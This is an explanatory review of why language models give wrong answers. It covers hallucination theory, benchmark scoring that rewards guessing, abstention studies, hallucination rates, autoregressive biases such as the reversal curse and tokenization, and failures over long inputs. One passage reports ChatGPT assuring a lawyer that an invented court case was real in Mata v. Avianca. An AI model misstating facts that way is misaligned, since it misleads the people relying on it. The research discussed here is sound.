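The $\delta$ term lets the theorem hold for a model that answers every question with "I don't know" and so makes no errors. Suppose 10% of the answers in the training text are "I don't know". The model gives that response a probability of 100%, so $\delta$ is 0.9. The classifier rejects the other 90% of valid answers, so $2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is also 0.9. The two terms cancel, and the bound falls below zero.

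Such a model would be terrible at predicting text, so pretraining strongly discourages it. If the model's total probability for the texts above the threshold is too high or too low, rescaling it lowers the average penalty, so training tends to shrink $\delta$. Post-training doesn't aim to match the training text, so developers can give up some of that match to get a model that abstains when it should. That model can still report its confidence accurately. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, therefore calls it a misconception that hallucinations are inevitable.

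The birthday result also depends on assuming that each answer is random, independent of all the others, and can be written in only one way. It assumes too that questions come from the same distribution in training and in use. Real facts often have clues: a surname can help predict nationality, and a graduation year can help predict age. *Innovation* (2026) examines an earlier bound from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). In its general form, that bound becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. Removing this limit required an extra assumption about how probabilities are spread over facts.

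The seen-once explanation fits invented references less well. Authors list their papers on web pages, CVs and publication servers, so few references should appear only once, yet invented references have long been a common kind of hallucination. "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" acknowledges this and suggests that a model stores such facts poorly compared with a simple database of titles. That is probably right, but it means the share of facts seen once can badly underestimate how much a model invents.

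### Scoring that rewards a guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so even a guess that is unlikely to be right raises the expected score. If a model knows 600 answers out of 1,000 and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others, it scores 60% by abstaining on those and 64% on average by guessing. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) traces school exams scored this way back to at least 1916 and notes that by 1936 critics were pointing out that they encourage guessing.

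Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade replies to real users, and under its instructions the grader could score "I don't know" below an otherwise fair answer that contains invented facts. Developers use benchmark results to choose training data and methods and to decide which models to release, so a change that reduces both hallucinations and accuracy looks like it made the model worse.

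The *Nature* version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, April 2026), illustrates this with two OpenAI models from 2025. It uses SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
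| o4-mini, told to give its best guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to give its best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives almost four times as many wrong answers. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate.

The incentive is real, but how much hallucination it causes in current models is uncertain. This work does not include a comparison of the same model trained under two scoring rules. GPT-5-mini also shows that a developer can release a model that abstains on most hard questions even though abstaining loses points.

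In mathematics, an invented fact can be an unsupported premise, such as a lemma that the model states without proof or credits to a paper that doesn't contain it. A grader that looks only at the final answer can give full marks to an argument that relies on one. A proof checked in Lean avoids this problem, because Lean accepts a step only if it follows from axioms, definitions or results already proved in the system. People still have to check that the formal statement means what the original theorem says.

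### The break-even confidence

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −$L$. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right expects

$$p - (1-p)L$$

from answering. This is above zero when $p > L/(1+L)$. With no penalty, any guess is worth making. A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. (The 2025 preprint lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, which is a slip.) Giving abstentions partial credit has the same effect: if "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns nothing, one should again answer only above 75%.

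Penalties like these are old, and some national exams use them. The proposal is new in that it would state the rule in the question itself, within the main benchmarks instead of separate hallucination tests. A model could then guess only when the rule favours guessing.

The *Nature* paper reports a February 2026 test of this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The test included a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. On plain questions, the safeguard cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30, and all four models gained. With no penalty, a different safeguard that picked the better of two answers also helped slightly, but the change of safeguard makes the results harder to compare.

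The four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

### Models that ignore the stated penalty

Models responded even less in other tests. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models penalties from 0.1 to 100 for wrong answers. At a penalty of 100, answering improves the expected score only above 99% confidence, yet the models still answered almost every question, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

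Wang and colleagues then had a program decide when to abstain by comparing each model's stated confidence with the break-even point. On the hard questions, at penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's score from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale that divides out the size of the penalty. They conclude that the models often have a usable sense of their own uncertainty but don't act on it. The results on the hard questions only partly support this. Even with the program, every model scored below zero, so always abstaining would have beaten all of them. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89% on these questions and was off by an average of about 50 percentage points.

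A model may also abstain often regardless of the penalty, so a high abstention rate alone can be mistaken for caution. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line included, the abstention rate fell by 0.8 percentage points when the threshold was raised from 50% to 90%, though it should have increased.

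To test whether the models simply didn't know how likely they were to be right, Moon showed them their own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it. These small models still had trouble applying the rule. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

These results don't refute the proposal, which is about what developers should reward, and developers had not trained these models to follow stated thresholds. But they suggest that changing the instructions will achieve little by itself. Moon also tried to train one of the models, OLMo 3 7B, to answer or abstain according to the threshold, using examples at 50% and 90%. At a threshold of 30%, which it had not seen in training, it answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 50%. Its learned caution was also fragile.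 At a threshold of 75% it answered 1% of questions, and adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised that to more than 93%. The same training worked better on a Qwen model, so these failures may reflect one model and one recipe more than training in general.

An external rule like the one Wang and colleagues used is more predictable, because a higher threshold can never lead to more answers. The rule still depends on good confidence estimates. When Moon adjusted the estimates on one set of trivia questions and applied them to another with more obscure subjects, the rule let through so many wrong answers at the 75% threshold that abstaining on every question would have scored higher.

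### What happens inside the model

Researchers have studied model internals to find out whether models lack the information they need to abstain, or have it but it affects their behavior too little. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain. They recorded each model's confidence, measured as the probability it gave to its chosen answer, then repeated the questions with an added option to abstain. The recorded confidence was a far better predictor of which questions a model declined than the question's difficulty or topic.

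To test whether confidence causes the decision, they intervened in Gemma's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing a question. They averaged this activity over 25 high-confidence questions, subtracted the average over 25 low-confidence ones, and then added or subtracted the difference while the model worked on new questions. Adding it made the model abstain less, and subtracting it made the model abstain more. However, the team chose its high- and low-confidence examples by the gap between the model's best answer and the abstain option, so the intervention may change willingness to answer as well as confidence. In a follow-up analysis, they attributed most of the effect to confidence, but the experiment can't fully separate the two.

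Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied cases where a model makes the wrong choice between answering and abstaining. They gave ten open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. For each question, they subtracted the model's highest score for any token that could begin an abstention, such as the start of "Don't know", from its highest score for any other token. A positive margin means that the model is about to answer. The margin predicted whether the model would answer or abstain 97.6% of the time. The models' scores did reflect the difference between the two kinds of question, since the margin was usually lower for unanswerable ones, but it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

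The margin is a sum of contributions from hundreds of components across the model's layers. To find out which ones matter, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each component and trained the gates to separate the two kinds of question. They then added pressure to open all the gates and, separately, pressure to close them. The paper calls the components whose gates resisted, typically about 5% of the total, the commit-abstain circuit. The components that push towards answering tend to be in earlier layers than those that push towards abstaining. When a model wrongly answers a question, the push towards an answer has built up before the late components act, and they are too weak to reverse it.

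Strengthening the late components up to threefold reduced wrongful answers by about a third, but it also made the models decline nearly a third more of the questions they should have answered. However, when the researchers removed the components that favour answering, the models switched from abstaining to answering far more often than the reverse. The name "commit" is therefore too simple, because these components seem to help the model distinguish questions it should answer from those it should decline, as well as push it to answer.

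A small classifier trained on the components' individual contributions provides the strongest evidence that the models contain unused information. In 81% of cases it decided correctly whether to answer, compared with 69% for the models' own margins, and it wrongly declined 13% of answerable questions instead of 32%. The study covers questions that have no answer or whose answer is missing from the supplied text, but not a question like Kalai's birthday, which has an answer that the model gets wrong. Its results may not carry over to the much larger models that most people use.

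### Current rates

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures factual recall in current models, with questions on business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. It reports accuracy, which is the share of all questions answered correctly, and a net score, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. Its hallucination rate has an unusual denominator:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

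The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so it measures what the model does when it doesn't know.

Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, has both the best accuracy (79%) and the best net score (67), so it must have answered about 79 − 67 = 12% of the questions wrongly. It failed to give a correct answer to 21%, which makes its hallucination rate about 12/21, or 57%. Both published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. Even the most accurate model on this test therefore gives a false answer more often than not when it fails to give a correct one. Leaving aside partial answers, about 13% of the answers it does give are wrong, and nothing distinguishes them from the correct ones for a reader or for a developer who wants to train another model on the model's answers.

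Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, has a hallucination rate of 4%, so it answered at most about 4% of all questions wrong. It gives fewer correct answers as a result. Fable 5.2, at different settings, has the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64. Argon's net score is therefore no higher than 64, which means its accuracy is at most about 66%.

Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, and Fable wins. With a penalty of 3, Fable's score would fall to 79 − 36 = 43. A model with a 4% hallucination rate could beat that with an accuracy of just 50%, since 50 − 3 × 2 = 44. But models should not be judged on hallucination rate alone, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, has one of the lowest rates on the test, at 8%. The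 rate can also rise while a model improves. If a model went from 60% correct and 20% wrong to Fable's figures, it would give fewer wrong answers, but its hallucination rate would rise from 50% to 57%.

### Search tools and invented court cases

Many assistants can now search the web or a company's documents and answer from what they find. This helps most with the facts that are hopeless according to the theorem, since a birthday that appears in a single obituary is easy to look up and very hard to remember. But a model may still answer when its search finds nothing. In two of the three question sets that Nguyen and colleagues used, the model is given a text that doesn't contain the answer, and models often answered those questions too. OpenAI also points out that some questions have no available answer, so accuracy won't reach 100% however good the search is.

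*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies the same scoring to commercial products that answer from a collection of documents. It subtracts 4 points for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile only at 80% confidence or more. The products aren't told about the penalty, so the score reflects how they behave as sold.

Invented facts have caused some of their clearest harm in court. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York, the passenger's lawyers filed a brief in 2023 that cited six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered yes. Neither the airline's lawyers nor the judge could find the decisions, and the judge fined two of the passenger's lawyers and their firm $5,000. Asking the same model again was a poor check because the second answer came from the same unreliable source as the first. A search of a legal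 database would have shown within minutes that all six decisions were invented.

The version of ChatGPT the lawyers used could not consult such a database. Current assistants often can, but courts have continued to sanction lawyers for invented citations. Looking up a citation shows whether the case exists, but someone has to read the decision to find out whether a quotation or ruling attributed to it was invented.

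## Wrong answers that follow common patterns in the training text

Language models make mistakes even when the prompt contains everything they need, and many of these wrong answers resemble text that is more common than the right answer. In one decoding test, the correct output was "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". McCoy, Yao and colleagues predicted such errors from the way developers train models in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). The example comes from the journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), which covers five models and 11 simple tasks.

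### The pull towards a likely sentence

The message was in rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. "Chanted" becomes "punagrq" and "changed" becomes "punatrq", so anyone who decodes letter by letter can tell them apart. McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain why a model may not. Applied to the two candidate words, it gives

$$\frac{P(\text{changed}\mid\text{cipher})}{P(\text{chanted}\mid\text{cipher})}=\frac{P(\text{cipher}\mid\text{changed})}{P(\text{cipher}\mid\text{chanted})}\times\frac{P(\text{changed})}{P(\text{chanted})}$$

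The first ratio on the right compares how well the two words fit the cipher text. It should be zero, because only "chanted" fits, but a model learns the cipher imperfectly from examples. Suppose its reading of the cipher favours "chanted" by 100 to 1, while "changed" is 1,000 times as likely in such a sentence. The odds are then 10 to 1 for the wrong word. If its reading favoured "chanted" by 10,000 to 1, the odds would be 10 to 1 for the right word. This describes how a text predictor should behave, and McCoy and colleagues don't claim that the model does this calculation.

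The test used 100 sentences from a news site, a version of each with some words swapped for unlikely ones of the same length, and a third version with the words of the second shuffled. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The same procedure solves each task whichever sentence is the answer, but GPT-4's accuracy varied greatly across the three versions.

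| Task for GPT-4 | Answer is a likely sentence | Answer is an unlikely one |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

The direction of the effect makes sense, since people also find a sentence easier to copy than a jumble of words. The size of the effect is more surprising, because a person who can decode one message letter by letter can decode any other.

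How common the task is also matters. Rot-13, which internet forums use to hide spoilers, is the most common of the 25 possible shifts in a large collection of web text, followed by shifts of 1 and 3. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with these three shifts and fewer than 3% with any of the other 22. In terms of the formula, it had seen too few examples of the rare shifts to decode them, so its output depended mostly on how likely an answer was in general. Given a sentence about a university professor encoded with a shift of 10, it produced "To be or not to be". Arithmetic showed the same pattern. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

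The models answered without writing out any steps. McCoy and colleagues claim only that unlikely answers and rare tasks are harder for them, not impossible, and Claude 3, from 2024, already did well on some rare shifts. The experiments also can't show that next-token prediction in particular is responsible. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system that learns the statistics of text would probably have a similar bias.

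### Ciphers after reasoning models

A reasoning model can write out the message one letter at a time, which turns a rare task into a series of easy ones. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The preview decoded 92% of the messages with the most likely answers and 47% of those with the least likely. Both figures are far above GPT-4's, but accuracy still depended on how likely the answer was.

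The effect of task frequency shrank much more, and at first it seemed to have disappeared. With acronyms, o1 scored 100% when it had to use the first letter of each word and 99.9% when it had to use the second, a much rarer task. But it used far more tokens on the rarer task, and the difference in accuracy returned on harder tests. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was clearly better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. A score near 100% can therefore hide a bias that appears on harder problems.

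Nobody appears to have rerun the full set of tests on the models of late 2026. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), a study of automatic prompt writing that includes several reasoning models, found that better prompts helped most with uncommon shifts, possibly because the prompts explained what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) offers a cleaner way to measure a preference for particular shifts. It gives small open models random strings of letters, for which no shift is more plausible than any other, so any consistent preference must come from the model.

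The best current models solve nearly all of the short symbol problems in Humanity's First Exam, but o1's results show that this doesn't prove the bias is gone. A model that can run code avoids the bias almost entirely, because a few lines of Python can decode any shift cipher, however odd the resulting sentence.

### The reversal curse

The order in which training text states a fact can matter as much as how often the fact appears. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The models learned to say what Barrington had directed, but they couldn't name the director when given the title.

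The reason lies in what a training step rewards. For a text with tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$, the penalty is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Each term in the penalty depends on the probability of one token, given the tokens before it. In the sentence about Barrington, her name comes before the title, so a training step makes the title more likely after the name. No term measures the probability of her name given the title. The step changes parameters that the model uses for all text, so it could also make her name more likely after the title, but nothing in the penalty requires this.

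Berglund and colleagues wrote 30 facts with the name first and 30 about other people with the description first. They added 30 paraphrases of each fact, keeping the name and description in the same order, and trained several models on them. The table gives the results for the largest model, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
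|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50% is partly due to the scoring, which required an exact match, since a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. The zeros are stronger evidence, because when the question gave the description, the model's probability for the right name was no higher than for a random name from the same training set. The model had not learned the reversed fact even weakly. The training set also included a third group of facts in both orders, to teach the model that facts can be reversed. This didn't help, and neither did larger models or more facts.

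These models can easily reason from "A is B" to "B is A" when the first statement is in the prompt, so the failure concerns what they retain from training. Berglund and colleagues point out that people often write the same fact in both orders, so a system that predicts text well should have learned to expect the second order after reading the first. Psychologists have found that people can also have trouble recalling things backwards, such as a string of digits. But someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can normally say who the first woman in space was.

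Evidence from real facts is weaker. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the second covers only the 1,573 pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, and it counts a success if any of ten attempts was right. On those pairs, the comparison is between 100% and 33%, but choosing pairs that GPT-4 got right in one direction exaggerates the difference. The parents are also much less famous than their children, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order of the names appeared in the training text.

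Later work supports the explanation based on the training penalty. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learns by predicting the next token, with GLM, which learns by filling in blanks and can use text on both sides of them. On one reversed task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. Changing Llama's fine-tuning method added about 70 points.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that even trillions of tokens leave many facts in one order only, because a few names and facts are extremely common and most are rare. They propose training on each text twice, once forwards and once backwards, while keeping names intact. The backwards version of the earlier example would be "'A Journey Through Time' of director the is Daphne Barrington", which trains the model to predict her name from the title.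 Models trained this way did far better on reversed questions than standard models trained with the same amount of computation.

These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how common the reversal curse is now. Next-token prediction still works the same way, so the problem probably remains for rare facts that appear in only one order, unless developers have added the other order to the training text. The best-known example, Tom Cruise and his mother, is no longer a useful test because so many articles about the reversal curse name them both.

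Reasoning can help somewhat. A model that can't recall whose mother Mary Lee Pfeiffer was can list famous actors and try to recall each one's mother, but this works only if the right actor is on its list. A search tool works better because it puts the relevant sentence in the prompt, where the model can use it whichever name comes first.

### Letters and digits inside tokens

Before text reaches a model, software splits it into tokens and replaces each with an identifying number. "Strawberry" might become three numbers, for "str", "aw" and "berry". The model receives only these numbers, which don't indicate that the word contains three r's. It has to learn how each token is spelled from text that reveals the spelling, such as spelling lists and typing errors.

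Models do learn how single-token words are spelled. In a test by McCoy and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 correctly spelled more than 99.7% of 1,000 such words. Counting letters is difficult for a model that answers at once because it has to recall the spelling, find the right letters and add them up before it writes anything. If it spells the word out first, each letter becomes its own token, which makes the counting much easier.

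Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five questions about how many times a letter appears in a word. The test was a check on the reasoning settings used in their study of shopping agents, *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*. The models had no tools and answered each question 100 times with reasoning off and 100 times with it on. Turning reasoning on raised overall accuracy from 80.3% to 99.3%.

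| Model | Spelled out the word, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.4% | 32.6% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.2% | 76.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 67.8% | 74.0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.0% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two Claude models usually spelled out the word in their visible answer, even with reasoning off, and never made a mistake. Halimeh and colleagues describe the link between spelling and accuracy as almost perfect. That is a little strong, since GPT-5.4 rarely spelled anything out and still did slightly better than Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. A better test would compare answers from the same model to the same question, with and without the word spelled out.

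"Waspbewwy" is "raspberry" with a w in place of every r, so counting the w's in one should be the same task as counting the r's in the other. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 was right about "raspberry" in 95 of 100 attempts and about "waspbewwy" in none. With reasoning on, it got all 100 right. Models have probably learned the answer for words like "raspberry" from the famous question about the r's in "strawberry". Memorized answers can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4 did well on two other invented words. "Raspberry" and "waspbewwy" may also split into tokens differently.

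Tokens can obscure digits in the same way. A tokenizer that groups digits in threes from the left splits 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7, but 234567 into 234 and 567. Because the groups don't line up, a model adding the two numbers has to work out which digits have the same place value. Writing out the digits one by one avoids this problem, and using a calculator avoids it more reliably.

A rarer failure involves tokens that hardly ever appear in a model's training text. Developers choose the list of tokens before they train the model, sometimes using a different collection of text. In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that this had left GPT-3 models with a token for "SolidGoldMagikarp", the username of a frequent Reddit poster. Training had barely adjusted the numbers that represent the token inside the model, so they carried almost no information about it. A request to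 repeat the name could produce the unrelated word "distribute", and similar tokens led to insults or evasive replies. Reasoning helps little, because the model can't spell out a token that it can't identify. Developers can prevent the problem by checking how often each token occurs in the training text and removing those that almost never appear.

### Familiar puzzles with altered terms

Common text can also influence a model's answer to a whole problem. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs one dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, and Halimeh and colleagues note that GPT-3 often did too. If the puzzle is changed so that the bat simply costs one dollar, the ball does cost 10 cents. A model that recognises the puzzle and repeats the famous answer of 5 cents will get this easier question wrong.

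*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested this idea with 97 well-known puzzles, each changed slightly so that the answer became obvious. The leading models of the time did well on the originals and poorly on the easy versions. A lack of reasoning ability does not easily explain this, since the altered puzzles need less reasoning. The researchers also wrote versions of 64 of the puzzles in a different setting, which helps separate trouble with the logic from the effect of familiar wording.

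An altered puzzle states everything needed to solve it, whereas the car wash question requires the model to supply a missing fact. The model only has to follow the puzzle as written instead of the one it resembles. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found a related weakness with counterintuitive probability problems, many of which need only elementary methods. Models did much worse on them than on standard exercises, and some correct answers seemed to depend on recognising familiar wording. Reasoning generally made the models more robust, but it did not remove the weakness as completely as it did for letter counting. A model that starts by mistaking an altered puzzle for a familiar one is unlikely to work through it afresh, and running code won't help if the code solves the original puzzle.

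### A small model and the 15 puzzle

Outsiders can only estimate which patterns were common in a commercial model's training data. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, the data journalist Aatish Bhatia (2026) avoided this problem by training a small model on data he had generated himself. He used the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid with one empty square until they are in order.

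Bhatia wrote each game as a sentence in a language of 17 tokens: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop. The first 16 tokens describe the starting board, the next ones give the tile that moves at each step, and the full stop means the puzzle is solved. A conventional algorithm solved a million random boards, and a small GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, learned to predict the next token from these solutions alone.

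The model made exactly the algorithm's moves on 2,996 of 3,000 new boards, solved two more with different moves, and failed on two. It can't have memorised the solutions, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards and training covered about one in ten million of them. The model had learned something general enough to solve nearly any randomly shuffled board.

Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from finished. The model made a few wrong moves and then tried to move a blocked tile. On an already solved board, it also started moving tiles instead of ending the game. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%, so checking for low confidence would not have caught them.

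These boards are easy for people but extremely unusual compared with the model's training data. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of being solved, so a set of a million would probably contain none. In every training game, a move followed the opening board, never a full stop. Bhatia's graph of accuracy by difficulty shows that the model played almost perfectly at difficulties with many training boards, but its accuracy dropped steeply on easier boards, which is the opposite of how people learn the puzzle.

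Every solution passes through a board that is one move from finished, so the model had, in a sense, seen the last move a million times. But that board was never written out, only implied by the opening board and all the moves since. The model had learned how to finish a long solution, but this didn't carry over to the same position at the start of a game. It had also seemed to know which tiles can move, since it almost never made an illegal move on random boards, but it made one within a few moves on an unfamiliar board. Its moves alone can't show whether such a model keeps track of the board internally.

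Large assistants learn from far more varied text, including explanations of puzzles like this one, and many would recognise a solved board. Bhatia's model therefore tells us little about how often they fail, but it does show that the same training data can produce both high accuracy and a basic gap. Every solution in that data was correct, and adding more random boards would hardly have helped. Only two boards are exactly one move from finished, and even a billion random boards would have about one chance in 5,000 of including either of them. Someone would have to notice that they were missing and add them deliberately.

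## Failures over long inputs, long conversations and long tasks

Bhatia's small model failed on boards that were easy but missing from its training data. Large assistants also have trouble when an input, a conversation or a task gets long, even if they can handle each part separately. A model may overlook a sentence in the middle of a contract, keep a guess it made before the user had finished explaining, or make one wrong step among hundreds of correct ones.

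### How attention selects from a long input

To predict the next token, a model has to find the relevant parts of everything before it. Nearly all current models do this with attention, a calculation that compares the current position with each earlier token. The current position has a list of numbers $q$, which encodes what to look for. Each earlier token $i$ has a list $k_i$ for matching and a list $v_i$ with the content it can pass on. The match between $q$ and $k_i$ gives a score $s_i$, and the scores determine the weights:

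$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The output is the weighted sum $\sum_i a_i v_i$. The weights add up to 1, so any weight on unrelated text leaves less for relevant text.

Suppose one token holds the answer and scores 10 points higher than each of $n$ unrelated tokens. Its weight is $e^{10}/(e^{10}+n)$, which is 96% with 1,000 unrelated tokens, 69% with 10,000 and 18% with 100,000. Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind gave a similar explanation in 2025, according to The Decoder. He said that a model that receives many tokens has to divide its attention among all of them. These percentages illustrate the mechanism but don't predict error rates, because real models repeat the calculation many times in each of dozens of layers and training can widen the gap between scores.

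Text that resembles the answer causes more errors than unrelated text. If a project log states a budget and then revises it nine times, all ten entries match a question about the budget almost equally well, and little besides their order shows which one is current. If the latest entry's attention score is two points higher than the others, it gets 45% of the attention weight that the ten entries share, but with 100 entries it gets only 7%. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of updates to the same few items and asked only for the final values. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of updates grew, even though the final values came just before the question, and the wrong answers were mostly earlier values. Telling the models to ignore the earlier updates helped little.

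### From "Lost in the Middle" to "Context Rot"

The best-known early measurement is *Lost in the Middle* (2023). It gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. With 20 documents, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered about 76% of questions correctly when the right document came first, 63% when it came last and 54% when it was tenth. The model scored 56% without any documents, so giving it the answer in the middle of the set was no better than giving it no documents.

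A year later, *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel. Most models did best with facts near the end of the input, and on long inputs they often did worse with facts at the start than with facts in the middle. The position where accuracy is lowest therefore depends on the model and the input length. *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) found that when a question requires several facts, accuracy also falls as the facts get further apart.

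Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, on simple tasks that stayed the same while the input grew. All became less reliable. In one test, models had to find a planted sentence, and accuracy fell faster with length when the sentence matched the question in meaning but shared few words with it. Adding sentences that resembled the answer lowered accuracy further, as the attention calculation would suggest. The calculation does not explain why models did better when the surrounding sentences were in random order than when they formed a coherent essay.

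Chroma also asked the models questions about a user's past chats. The models did better with a few hundred relevant tokens than with the whole history of about 113,000, which contained the same relevant passages. For an assistant with a memory, selecting the right passages first can therefore help more than supplying everything. A third test, copying a long list of repeated words, is harder to interpret because the output grew with the input.

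Models have improved much since then. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.6* (Anthropic, February 2026) reports results on a test in which the model must reproduce the reply to one of eight nearly identical requests in a conversation of up to a million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%, compared with 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model released about four months earlier. Newer models have since replaced both. A model that scores 76% may still often confuse similar passages, and one that accepts a million tokens may not use all of them equally well.

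### Instructions spread over several messages

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found large drops in performance even in conversations of only a few short messages, when users revealed what they wanted bit by bit.

They took 600 instructions from existing tests and split each into pieces. In one arithmetic problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in later messages. A model given only the rate and the target will reasonably answer three hours, but it has to change its answer to five once the user mentions the melting.

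Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models ten times on each instruction in three forms: the original, its pieces listed in one message, and its pieces spread over a conversation. In the conversations, GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models at the time.

| Task | Original instruction | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several messages |
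|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function | 97.4% | 95.7% | 68.1% |
| Query a database | 97.3% | 94.9% | 43.8% |
| Call software tools | 97.8% | 98.1% | 36.3% |
| Solve an arithmetic problem | 90.2% | 89.3% | 64.3% |

Across all models, scores for the list averaged 95% of those for the original (middle column), which rules out the simplest explanation, that splitting the instruction lost information or made the wording awkward.

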